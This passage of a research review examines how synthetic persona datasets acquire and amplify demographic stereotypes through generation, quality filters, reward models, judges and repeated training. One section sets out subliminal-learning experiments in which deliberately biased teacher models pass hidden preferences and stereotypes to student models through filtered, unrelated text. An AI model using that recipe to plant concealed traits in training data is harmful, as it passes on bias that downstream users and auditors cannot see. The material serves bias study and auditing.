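A dataset could satisfy this checklist and still link Filipino nurses to junior posts, because no item covers associations between attributes. Bae's proposals for documentation would help. Builders would provide a machine-readable list of the attributes they treated as independent, and report the official figures they sampled separately from the combinations they checked. They should also give the date of those figures and the population they cover, since both changed the result for Korea. For free-text personas, the exact prompts and the rules for rejecting records matter just as much.

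Builders don't always release what an auditor needs. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a collection of 1,031,732 personas built from Persona Hub, Nemotron and two other sources. The builders warn that its gender split comes from the model and doesn't represent a population, and they recommend bias audits. But they haven't released the full collection or the pipeline, so outsiders can't do such an audit.

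Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to discrimination. This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

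## What quality filters remove and what they leave

Most builders filter generated data before they release it. A quality filter checks each item separately for fluency, consistency, faithfulness or toxicity, then accepts or rejects it. A language model that does this job is called a critic. A filter might reject a crude caricature as bad writing, but because it judges items one at a time, a critic has no more reason than a human reviewer to reject Tess's record. Synthetic-Persona-Chat is a good test case because its builders described their filters in detail.

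### How the Synthetic-Persona-Chat pipeline works

Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2024) expanded a collection of persona sentences from 4,723 to 10,371 in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*. Crowdworkers had written the original sentences, such as "I am a pharmacist", for Persona-Chat. The team grouped these by meaning and had a language model identify the question each group answers, such as "What is your job?" The model then generated more questions, for a total of 188. The team gave the model five random persona sentences, told it to imagine being the person they described, and asked it one of the questions. They discarded answers too similar to existing sentences.

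To build a profile, they drew sentences at random until they had five that neither contradicted nor repeated each other. They checked for contradictions with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. They then paired profiles that had several topics in common, expecting such people to have more to talk about. Because the draw is random, a profile should contain few associations between, say, job and hobby, apart from any that the contradiction check introduces. The random draw does not prevent such associations in the dialogues.

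For each pair of profiles, a model with 24 billion parameters read five sample conversations and wrote several new ones. A critic chose the best, which joined the pool of samples for the next round. The critic consisted of three kinds of "expert", each a prompt to the same model:

- *Quality experts* compared two conversations and picked the deeper, more coherent or more likeable one. On conversations that people had already rated, they agreed with the human ranking 84% to 96% of the time, depending on the criterion. The winner was decided by majority vote.
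- *The faithfulness expert* rejected conversations that contradicted a profile, such as one in which a vegetarian loves steak.
- *The toxicity expert* answered the question "Is this conversation toxic? Why?" The team intended it to catch bias as well as hate, but the prompt mentions neither.

### What three rounds of selection achieved

After each round, crowdworkers compared 200 of the new conversations with Persona-Chat conversations between the same two characters, and said which one was synthetic.

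| Round | Synthetic conversation judged artificial | Human conversation judged artificial | Tie | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2% | 30.1% | 52.7% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% | 76.6% |

The share of synthetic conversations that raters identified fell by about half from the first round to the last. The last figure is less reliable because it comes from 11 raters instead of 50, and their agreement was 0.22, down from 0.41 (1 is perfect). In every round, raters mistook the human conversation for the synthetic one more often than they identified the synthetic one correctly. Persona-Chat's dialogues are often disjointed, so a synthetic conversation may do well in this test by being smoother than what people wrote. Jandaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce realistic low-quality conversations, such as one in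 which somebody interrupts.

To measure faithfulness, raters chose which of eight statements a conversation supported. Four were true of the speakers, and the score is the share of choices that were correct, so guessing would give about 50%. The score hardly changed between rounds, but it fell from 78% to 66% when the team removed the faithfulness expert and repeated the first round.

Perspective API rated 53 Persona-Chat conversations as strongly toxic, but no more than three in any round of the synthetic ones. The team attributes the difference to the toxicity filter built into the generating model, so it isn't evidence that the critic worked. In one conversation that the team removed from the release, a restaurant worker calls the boss "a real jerk". The synthetic dialogues also covered slightly fewer topics than the human ones.

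None of these tests counted the speakers' genders or origins, or compared how the dialogues portray different groups. The results show that fluency and faithfulness improved, but not whether stereotypes changed. The team also acknowledges that the model's quality limits the dataset, because the critics use the same model. If that model writes most nurses as women, it is unlikely to mark a dialogue down for including a female nurse.

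### How acceptance rates change the mix

Suppose a model writes 1,000 nurses, of whom 800 are women. A filter that accepts 90% of both sexes keeps 720 women and 180 men, and the share of women is still 80%. If it accepts 90% of the women and 60% of the men, it keeps 720 women and 120 men, and the share rises to 86%. In general, a filter multiplies the odds of one kind of item against another by the ratio of their acceptance rates:

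odds after = odds before × (acceptance rate of women / acceptance rate of men)

Here the odds go from 4 to 4 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 6. If the accepted nurses then serve as examples for the next round, and the model reproduces their mix exactly, the filter multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. After three rounds the odds are 4 × 1.5³ = 13.5, or about 93% women. The shift would be slower in a pipeline that keeps its older examples in the pool, as Synthetic-Persona-Chat does, and faster if the model exaggerates the pattern in its examples.

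The same arithmetic limits what a filter can repair. In *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated training text in Indian languages, quality classifiers flagged 3.4% of the output. If a filter rejected 3.4% of the nurses, and every rejected nurse were a woman, the share of women would fall only from 80% to 79.3%. Rejection becomes very wasteful when a group is nearly absent. In the occupational audit by van der Linden and colleagues, the fitted share of Black personas in the median occupation was about 30 in 10,000. Reaching the real share of 11.1% by rejection alone would mean discarding about 9,730 of every 10,000 personas, and it would be impossible if the model had written no Black personas at all.

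Choosing the best of several candidates can have a much larger effect than accepting or rejecting each one separately. Suppose a model writes four versions of a conversation, each with an 80% chance of a typical outcome. If the critic always chooses a typical version when there is one, the chosen conversation is atypical only when all four versions are, so 99.8% of the chosen conversations are typical (1 − 0.2⁴).

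In Synthetic-Persona-Chat, the candidate dialogues in each comparison share the same two profiles, so the choice between them affects only what the dialogue adds to those profiles. When Joan refuses Liza's request for leave, for example, Liza might argue in some candidates and accept in others. If the quality experts tend to select the more agreeable version, almost every such conversation in the dataset could end with Liza accepting the refusal.

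The acceptance rates in these examples are invented, though the arithmetic is correct. Jandaghi and colleagues did not report rates by group. Whether real filters accept groups at different rates depends on what each filter tests.

### Consistency and plausibility checks

A consistency check is meant to remove impossible personas, such as a three-year-old surgeon, but it may also remove personas that are merely unusual.

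Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, used such a check to build 1,586 personas for testing how well models adapt to different users. They sampled attributes from a census file of individual survey responses, had GPT-4 reject profiles that looked inconsistent (about 8.5%), and drew replacements. The paper doesn't make clear whether all the attributes in a profile came from one respondent. If they did, each rejected profile described a real person, barring survey errors. If the team combined attributes from different respondents, some of the rejected profiles may have been impossible.

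Castricato and colleagues reported the rejection rate but not which profiles were rejected. Their final personas closely matched the census on individual attributes, but that comparison would not reveal missing combinations. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the profiles before the check. At the reported rate, its share would fall only to 9.2% if its members were rejected twice as often as everyone else, but to 1.6% if all the rejected profiles came from that group. A check with a low rejection rate therefore can't remove much of a large group, but it could eliminate a small one defined by an unusual combination of traits.

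Unusual people can pass the filters. One published profile describes a 73-year-old woman, born in the Philippines, who has retired from a managerial job and has an income of $178,900. Errors can also pass, as in the profile of a ten-year-old schoolgirl whose employment status is "Unemployed".

Indirect evidence suggests that filters may reject some kinds of personas more often than others. Liu, Diab and Fried found that models were worse at speaking for personas with an unusual combination of traits. A model with that difficulty may also judge such a combination inconsistent. The contradiction check in Synthetic-Persona-Chat carries a similar risk, since an earlier inference model took men as the default. A model with similar associations might find "I am a mechanic" harder to reconcile with "I am a mother" than with "I am a father". Both are inferences that a builder could test by swapping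 one attribute at a time and comparing rejection rates.

### What the faithfulness condition rules out

Jandaghi and colleagues define faithfulness mathematically. Let D be a conversation, π any sentence in either speaker's profile, and M a model that estimates how likely the sentence is to be true. The conversation is faithful if, for every π,

P_M(π | D) ≥ P_M(π)

A conversation passes the filter only if reading it makes no persona sentence less likely. If a persona includes "I am a vegetarian" and the speaker says they love steak, that sentence becomes less likely, so the filter correctly rejects the conversation.

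The condition also excludes conversations that don't contradict the profile. By Bayes' theorem, it is equivalent to P_M(D | π) ≥ P_M(D), which means a person with the attribute must be at least as likely to say these things, under M, as people in general. Suppose the profile says "I am a nurse" and the speaker mentions being a man. If M puts the share of men at 50% among all adults but 5% among nurses, this remark cuts the probability that the speaker is a nurse to a tenth of what it was, so the conversation fails the condition.

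A more accurate model would not fix this. If M correctly estimated that 10% of nurses are men, the probability would fall to a fifth, and the conversation would still fail. Applied strictly, the condition rejects every male nurse whose conversation reveals his gender and nothing else relevant, while female nurses pass. It does the same to anyone who reveals a trait that is less common among people with one of their stated attributes.

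That follows from the definition, but the expert in the pipeline is probably more lenient. Its prompt has the model check whether the conversation contradicts either profile, and includes worked examples. In one, a speaker claims to be very short, a fact from the partner's profile. The example still counts as faithful because both people could be short. A male nurse would pass easily by that standard.

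However, the expert rejects a conversation if it makes a contradiction any more likely, whatever the model answers. It checks this by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" with and without the conversation. A weak association between nursing and women could be enough to cause a rejection. The improvement from 66% to 78% shows that the expert removes real contradictions, but it's unknown how many unusual, consistent speakers it also removes.

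### Toxicity filters

Toxicity filters let through stereotypes phrased as praise. They can also miss disparaging ones, as Perspective API did in the workplace conversations that Dammu and colleagues collected.

The opposite error is to remove harmless speech because of who seems to be speaking. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which toxicity detectors were more likely to label tweets in African American Language as offensive. The paper's own experiments are on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a model's answers. Builders can use these scores to select the best answers.

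One study used automatic rules to rewrite 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in African American Language. All 17 reward models tested were less accurate at picking the better answer in the rewritten version, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. All 17 also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than the rewritten one.

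The results for text written by people were much less consistent. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Readers had rated the automatically rewritten text as only moderately natural, so awkward wording may partly explain its scores. The human texts have a weakness too, because Mire and colleagues had to score them without a prompt. On balance, the evidence shows that some reward models penalise the dialect, but you can't tell which without testing them.

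None of these studies filtered persona dialogues. But if a detector or reward model penalises a dialect, filtering with it will remove some of the speakers who use that dialect, and those who remain will sound more like everybody else. An auditor who checks only the stated ethnicity in the profiles could miss this, because a candidate conversation in mainstream English would replace the rejected one.

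### Demographic bias in reward models and judges

Reward models can also prefer stereotyped content. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whether seven open reward models gave the highest score to a stereotype about a group, its opposite or an irrelevant statement. One model consistently preferred the stereotype across groups, and another did so for race. Most of the others preferred the stereotype and its opposite about equally. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group didn't reliably reduce the bias. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the results are better evidence that reward models differ than of how current ones behave.

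Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They gave a reward model pairs of requests with the same answer, differing only in the race or gender of the person in the prompt, in cases where neither should matter. The model scored the answer higher with the White version of the prompt in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher with the male version in 73.8%.

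The effect on a dataset depends on how the builder uses the scores. If the builder picks the best of several answers to the same prompt, a constant bonus for White or male prompts cancels out. If the builder keeps everything above a fixed score, the bonus lets more items about White people and men through. The average bonus was about 0.24 on the model's own scale, but you can't estimate how many personas are lost as a result without knowing how closely the scores cluster around the threshold.

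The bonus also varied somewhat. Demir and colleagues found that answers gained more from the prompt they were written for than from its counterpart. The reward model therefore favours answers tailored to the person's race or gender, even where these are irrelevant. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers doesn't cancel that preference, so in a persona dataset it could favour the version of a conversation in which Liza mentions Manila.

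Model judges, which are instructed to compare or rate texts, also have measurable defaults. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared judges' ratings with those of human annotators from different groups. Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the ratings of all the instruction-tuned judges were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators, while the gaps between men and women were negligible. The study measured agreement with annotators rather than which personas a judge accepts, but filtering personas for offensiveness or naturalness relies on the same kind of rating.

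Explicit gender and ethnicity labels may matter less than you would expect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six judges chose between two texts labeled with descriptions of their supposed authors. Swapping "male" and "female" changed how often a judge chose the first text by at most about 6 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels had similarly small effects. With 100 pairs per dataset, shifts of that size could be noise. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" had far larger effects, up to 74 points for one judge. The judges often didn't mention the label in their written explanations.

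This is evidence against the simplest worry, that a critic marks a text down because its author is Black or a woman. But a critic could still favour some ethnic groups indirectly. In the personas that Cao and colleagues audited, education was associated with ethnicity, so a critic that favours educated speakers would also favour some ethnic groups. Marioriyad and colleagues tested labels on answers and stories, so applying their results to personas is an inference.

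Image datasets offer more direct evidence. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender predicted the scores reward models gave images. It warns that using such scores to curate a dataset "implicitly applies a demographically skewed filter". A text filter may not have the same bias, but a builder can test whether race and gender predict its scores too.

### Judges that prefer familiar text

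Many pipelines use one model, or two from the same family, to write and to judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own family. They had open models from four families judge answers from all four, with no model judging its own answers. The study used 194 prompts and collected 9,312 judgements.

The team kept the answers fixed and compared judges, asking, for example, whether Qwen's answers did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make a judge from a strong family look biased just because that family's models write better answers. Judges from all four families preferred their own family's answers, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma, and 6.7 on average.

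Most of this preference seems to reflect how predictable the text is. Judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that the link is a correlation. They also found that judges changed their choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places, so a critic that compares candidates in only one order picks many of its winners by position.

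Other studies also suggest that wording matters. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and favoured answers from models in their family by about as much. Showing or hiding the models' names made little difference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' own wording by having judges rate sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared, but returned when the team added labels naming the model that had made each selection, whether or not the labels were true.

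If a dataset combines personas from several models, a critic that favored its own model family would increase that family's share of the dataset and make its default traits more common. In Amidei and colleagues' questionnaires, 91% of the personas from GPT-3.5 were women, compared with 22% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. An equal mix would be 56.5% women. A critic that accepted 55% of GPT-3.5's personas and 48% of Llama's would raise this to about 59%, a fairly small shift compared with the difference between the two models.

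When one model writes all the candidates, as in Synthetic-Persona-Chat, the critic can't favour one model family over another. But some candidates are still more predictable than others. If the critic gives higher scores to predictable text, it will tend to choose the conversation with the most typical details, much as human raters did in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Using a critic from another family may not help much, because many models would predict that a nurse is female.

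Re-seeding could strengthen this tendency. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites research in which models that repeatedly revised their own text made it more fluent but also increased their preference for it. Synthetic-Persona-Chat has a similar loop, but it selects conversations instead of revising them. A fall in the detection rate over three rounds could mean that the conversations became more like human ones, more like each other, or both.

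### Filters that look for stereotypes

Quality filters are still worth using. They remove broken text, open abuse and speakers who contradict their profiles. A dataset in which a speaker described as vegetarian loves steak is of little use for training or simulation. Audits that count traits in the profiles also need speakers to match those profiles, since otherwise the counts mean little.

A builder could add a filter for stereotypes, which works best for portrayal, where the problem can appear in a single sentence. A detector like the one Wu and colleagues built for personas of people with Down syndrome might flag Tess because she "never complains". It would not flag the plain statement that she is a ward nurse, even if no Filipino nurse in the dataset holds a senior post.

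Such a filter could also change the dataset's composition by rejecting personas that fit a stereotype. If it accepted 60% of female nurses and 90% of male ones, the share of women would fall from 80% to 73% after one round and, with re-seeding, to 54% after three rounds and 44% after four. The filter has no target, so it wouldn't stop at an even split or at the real share. It would also reject otherwise acceptable nurse personas because they are women.

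A dataset can pass quality filters and still contain stereotypes. *BhashaKritika*'s quality classifiers flagged few texts, but the paper still reports strong gender and religious associations in the Hindi part of the corpus. It measured how closely words for each group were associated with particular sets of other words. For religion, the effect size was 1.14 in the generated textbook-style Hindi, down from 1.43 in the web pages the model had worked from. The generated text was less biased than its sources, but these figures don't show how much the classifiers contributed to the difference.

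### Quotas over the whole set

A quota sets proportions directly. To get an even split from 800 female and 200 male nurse personas, a builder keeps all the men and a random 200 of the women. This discards 600 good personas but doesn't overshoot the target. The builder has to apply the quota after the quality filters, because filters that reject men and women at different rates could otherwise make the split uneven again.

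Quotas on single attributes leave associations between attributes in place. The ten nurses satisfy a quota for origin, yet none of the Filipino nurses holds a senior post. To correct this, the builder needs a quota for each combination of origin and post. With more attributes, some combinations will have no personas, so the builder can't fill them by selection. Personas with no stated gender or origin don't fit into any combination. Quotas also don't change how personas are portrayed.

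*SynQuE* (2025) describes a way to choose among synthetic datasets by their similarity to a small sample of real data. Because it compares whole datasets, it can detect skews that no single record shows. But someone has to choose the real sample, and the paper warns that if that sample is biased, the method will favour synthetic datasets with the same bias.

A quota should work better than a stereotype detector for composition and association because it acts directly on the proportions, but a detector is the better tool for portrayal. This is inferred from how the two methods work, since none of these studies compared them on the same personas.

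In a related training experiment, Demir and colleagues rewarded a small model for giving equally good answers to matched prompts about different groups, instead of scoring each answer separately. Compared with standard training, its answers differed less between groups in content and tone, with little loss of quality. But when the training data also included requests where race or gender mattered, the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did with standard training.

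A builder could use the matched pairs to test a filter by taking 1,000 accepted personas, changing only the gender or origin in each, and counting how many of the altered versions the filter rejects. If it rejects some groups more than others, the filter is adding its own skew. Otherwise, it will pass on the generating model's 80% unchanged.

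## What models trained on persona data learn from it

A language model learns by adjusting its weights so that each next word of the training text becomes more probable. If the text repeatedly calls Filipino nurses gentle and devoted, those words become more probable when the model describes one. It's harder to predict how far the change spreads. The model might also recommend lower salaries for these nurses, or it might behave as before because other training text outweighs the new sentences.

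No published study seems to have trained a model on Persona Hub, Nemotron-Personas or a similar collection and then measured the model's stereotypes. NVIDIA warns that models trained on unrepresentative data "inherit subtle biases", but gives no measurements. The simulated elections don't show the effects of training either, because they put the personas in the prompt and left the voting models' weights unchanged.

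Two studies trained models on persona-based data, but to answer other questions. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained detectors on hate speech that models had written from personas, which raised the average F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 70.7% to 78.4%. The score measures how well the model detects hate speech, not what it learned about the groups. *FSPO* (2025), which trains models on the preferences of synthetic personas, argues that how it refines the personas reduces "stereotypical personas". It illustrates the personas' diversity with three examples, which can't show proportions. The evidence on stereotypes comes from other generated text, mostly biographies, so applying it to persona datasets means extrapolating.

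### Personas as text and personas as prompts

When NVIDIA trains a model on its joined persona records, the model learns to predict the personas themselves, which is the most direct way for it to learn a stereotype. Training on dialogues is less direct if the developer trains only on the assistant's replies, because the model then learns how to answer a user like Liza rather than how to talk like her. It could still learn a stereotype, for instance if the assistant in the data gives simpler explanations to some groups.

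Models have less opportunity to learn stereotypes from personas that are used only to vary maths or logic problems. In NVIDIA's example, a problem about a teacher planning a field trip and one about a credit counsellor assessing a loan can require the same inference. The persona does not have to appear in the training text. The text may still contain stereotypes in its names, pronouns and jobs, such as a nurse who is always "she", but most of it is about the problem itself.

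### Bias inheritance from generated biographies

Bias inheritance occurs when a model passes on, and sometimes strengthens, its biases through the data it generates. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* by fine-tuning models on real text mixed with text the models had written themselves. Generated text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the mix.

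The half of the study on gender is the closest thing to an experiment on personas. Its real data was 3,600 biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies from the web, covering six professions. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote further biographies of about 100 words from prompts of six types:

| Type of prompt | Whose biography the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | Someone of a stated gender |
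| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | Someone of a stated gender, age and culture |
| Contextual, implicit | Someone with a given name |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | The "outstanding" one of two colleagues of stated gender |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, with ages and cultures added |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same, with only the names given |

A seventh, neutral prompt named only the profession. None of the prompts asked for a stereotype, so any stereotypes that appeared came from the model, as they do in a persona dataset.

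The fine-tuned models then did ten tasks, three of them about gender. Adding generated text to the fine-tuning data made the models better at identifying men's professions from real biographies and worse at identifying women's, at every share of generated text and with every type of prompt. The salaries they recommended rose for both sexes, but usually more for men. The differences between men and women were statistically significant in both tasks (p = 0.0047 for salaries), so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show how large they were.

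The model got worse at recognising what real women do, even though women were overrepresented in its training data. With the neutral prompt, Llama had written more women than men in most of the professions, including professor and software engineer. Li, Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the imbalance in Llama's original training text. Alternatively, the generated women may have been less realistic than the generated men. In either case, counting the women in the dataset would not have predicted the effect.

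The other seven tasks concerned Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture, and their generated data consisted of answers to survey questions. A 10% or 20% share of generated data generally helped with tasks such as detecting spam or hate speech. Generated data hurt performance on tasks more closely related to the bias, such as detecting misogyny or insults, and a larger share hurt more.

The direction of the shift also depends on the model. Four Qwen3 models behaved like Llama, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. In GPT-4o-mini, replacing half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones lowered the salaries recommended for men and raised those for women. A DeepSeek model also shifted in women's favour. The team suggests that alignment training made GPT-4o-mini favour underrepresented groups and that the generated data reinforced this.

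The team tried three remedies:

- *A warning* in front of each generated text said that it might contain bias. This worked best when the model had to identify professions.
- *Masking* replaced names and cultural labels with a placeholder, and gendered words with neutral ones. It helped most when the share of generated text was small.
- *An extra training penalty* grew with the distance between the average embedding of the real texts and that of the generated ones. It worked best for hiring and salary recommendations.

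None of these methods worked everywhere. Masking removes the word "woman" but leaves references to warmth and stamina in the rest of the description. The penalty compares averages, so a dataset could satisfy it by matching real biographies on average, even if the senior posts still went to one group.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's output can acquire a trait of the teacher even when the output contains no visible reference to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their work in 2026. Masking and filtering may therefore miss some biases, because they only work on words someone could find.

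Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the standard experiment:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student in many different ways for its favourite animal.

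The control is a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for five open models, each used as the base for both teacher and student. The table gives the average change in the probability of naming the target animal, in percentage points.

| Base model | Numbers from a neutral teacher | Numbers from an animal-loving teacher |
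|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | +9.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | +2.2 |

Only the largest Qwen model shows a big effect, and the 3B model's interval includes zero. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. According to Yanagisawa and colleagues, Cloud's team found reliable transfer only between models that started from the same weights. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer research in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as persona datasets do.

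The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It depends on the system prompt too. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving persona mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without one, compared with 8.9% before training. These findings may not apply to commercial models, since Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

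### Stereotypes as the hidden trait

The traits in these experiments were favourite animals, trees and bands and, in one case, a habit of answering in French. None was a social stereotype. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) did test stereotypes about race, gender, religion and poverty. Deliberately biased teacher models wrote stories, code and maths solutions, and filters removed anything that referred to the targeted group, even indirectly.

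The students then answered questions that gave no grounds for choosing between people, so the correct answer was "unknown". After training on the stories, their bias scores rose by an average of 16 to 25 points, depending on the model, on a scale that runs up to 100. These averages use each student's highest score during training, so they overstate the effect. Training on code had a smaller effect. The effect was much larger when the teacher came from the student's own model family. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points with data from its own family and by 6.6 with data from Llama.

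Stereotypes can therefore pass through text that never mentions the group, but the teachers in this study were deliberately biased. Data from ordinary teachers lowered the scores by 3 to 8 points. I think this result is the most relevant to persona datasets, which ordinary models generate. It's also mildly reassuring, though an ordinary teacher's personas would contain visible stereotypes that these filtered stories did not.

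Maths data had no meaningful effect on the scores, which fits the idea that personas in maths prompts have little influence on the trained model. This doesn't guarantee that maths data will never have an effect. When Yanagisawa and colleagues replaced the number sequences with worked solutions to maths problems, Gemma's probability of naming the target animal rose by 13.3 points, although the other four models gained about one point or less.

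*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) shows that scores from tests with an "unknown" option need careful interpretation, because training can change them by changing how often a model declines to answer. One small model trained on Gemma's answers seemed to follow stereotypes 20 points less often on questions where the context settled the answer. But it named a person in only 60% of cases, down from 99%, and when it did name someone, the improvement was under 5 points. Scores can also change by chance, since rerunning one untrained model with a different random seed turned 27% of its refusals into stereotyped answers.

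A loss of refusals probably doesn't fully explain Cho's result, because Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points while its average for other religions fell by 3.0, and the student models also wrote more stereotyped answers in free text. A developer who tests a model before and after training on personas should likewise include free text and run the original model twice to see how much its answers vary.

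### Repeated training on generated text

When each model is trained on text written by the previous one, small changes can build up. This loop changes the models' weights, whereas the re-seeding loop in Synthetic-Persona-Chat changed only the examples in the prompt.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the nurses in a set of real biographies are women, and that models are trained in rounds, each on the previous round's output. If each model learned and reproduced the share exactly, it would stay at 80%. If each model instead overproduces the typical value slightly, raising the odds to the power 1.2, the share reaches 97% after five rounds. If half of each round's training data is real, the share the model learns still rises, but it levels off at about 84%.

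A small group can also be missing from a sample by chance. If 0.3% of personas belong to the group, a random sample of 1,000 will include none of them about 5% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn from it how common the group is.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran such a loop in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. They first trained it on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions, then had it write replacements for five rounds. It either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a new one after seeing three real examples. In some runs they kept training the same model, and in others they restarted from an earlier version each round.

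To measure bias, they had the model choose between two professions for real biographies, such as nurse or physician. For each profession c, they subtracted its accuracy for women from its accuracy for men, then combined the differences:

gap = √(average over c of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

| Rounds after the first | Real text only | Continuations, same model | New texts, same model | Continuations, restarted | New texts, restarted |
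|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The first training on real biographies had widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2. The gap never rose above 13.2 in further rounds on real text, but it stayed above that level in every round on generated text, in all four settings. In the run with continuations and the same model, accuracy was 9 points lower for male nurses than for female nurses at the start, and 43 points lower after five rounds.

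The growth wasn't steady, though. With new texts and the same model, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to where it began. By then, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, had dropped from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give. The smaller gap isn't a recovery, because a model that does badly for everyone can have a small gap.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model's general quality visibly declines. The comparison with real text is stronger evidence for the growth in bias than for this order. In the run with continuations, MMLU had already fallen to 34% by the fourth round, but it also fell to 35% with real text, so much of the decline came from the repeated training itself. The researchers also cite improving perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but they measured it on each round's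 own training data, which may have become easier to predict.

The drift occurred in both experiments on repeated training, even though about half the data was real. In one, the continuations kept the opening of each real biography, so only about 52% of the text was model-written, but the gap still grew. In the other, Li, Chen and colleagues mixed 3,600 real biographies with an equal number of generated ones in every round, and the recommended salaries still rose for men and fell for women. Proskurina and colleagues cite 2024 research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse, the loss of rare content and quality over repeated training. But a model can avoid collapse and still become more stereotyped. Neither team varied the share of real data across repeated rounds, so there's no known safe proportion.

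Using several models to generate the personas may slow the narrowing. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on text from diverse sources helped preserve the variety of a model's output. Mixing sources would do less to counter defaults that the sources share, such as the Hispanic housekeepers in the occupational audit.

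## Changing how personas are generated

Filters and quotas can only choose among personas a model has already written. A builder can instead take some decisions away from the model. Instructions are a weak way to do this. Debiasing prompts hardly changed the associations in the audit by Cao and colleagues, and verbalized sampling recovers at best the mix in the training text. The methods in the table go further, but none clearly corrects all three levels.

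| Method | Composition | Association | Portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw attributes before writing | Yes | Only between attributes the builder controls | No |
| Write from real people's posts | No, it copies the platform's mix | Partly | Partly |
| Reweight finished personas | Yes, unless a group is missing | Yes, unless a combination is missing | No |
| Optimise for coverage of rare traits | No, it ignores real shares | Partly | Partly |
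| Review by members of the group | Little | Partly | Probably, but untested |

### Nemotron-Personas

The simulated elections suggest that sampled attributes should help, because the personas in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that came closest to the real result were bare census records. Nemotron-Personas starts from similar records and adds text. NVIDIA describes four steps:

1. Draw a score for each of five personality traits from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and convert it into a short description. About 7% of personas get "very high" on any one trait.
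2. Draw age, sex, education, occupation, place and other attributes from a probabilistic graphical model fitted to official statistics.
3. Have a language model write the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. Have a language model turn all this into nine descriptions, which present the person as a worker, a patient, a cook and so on.

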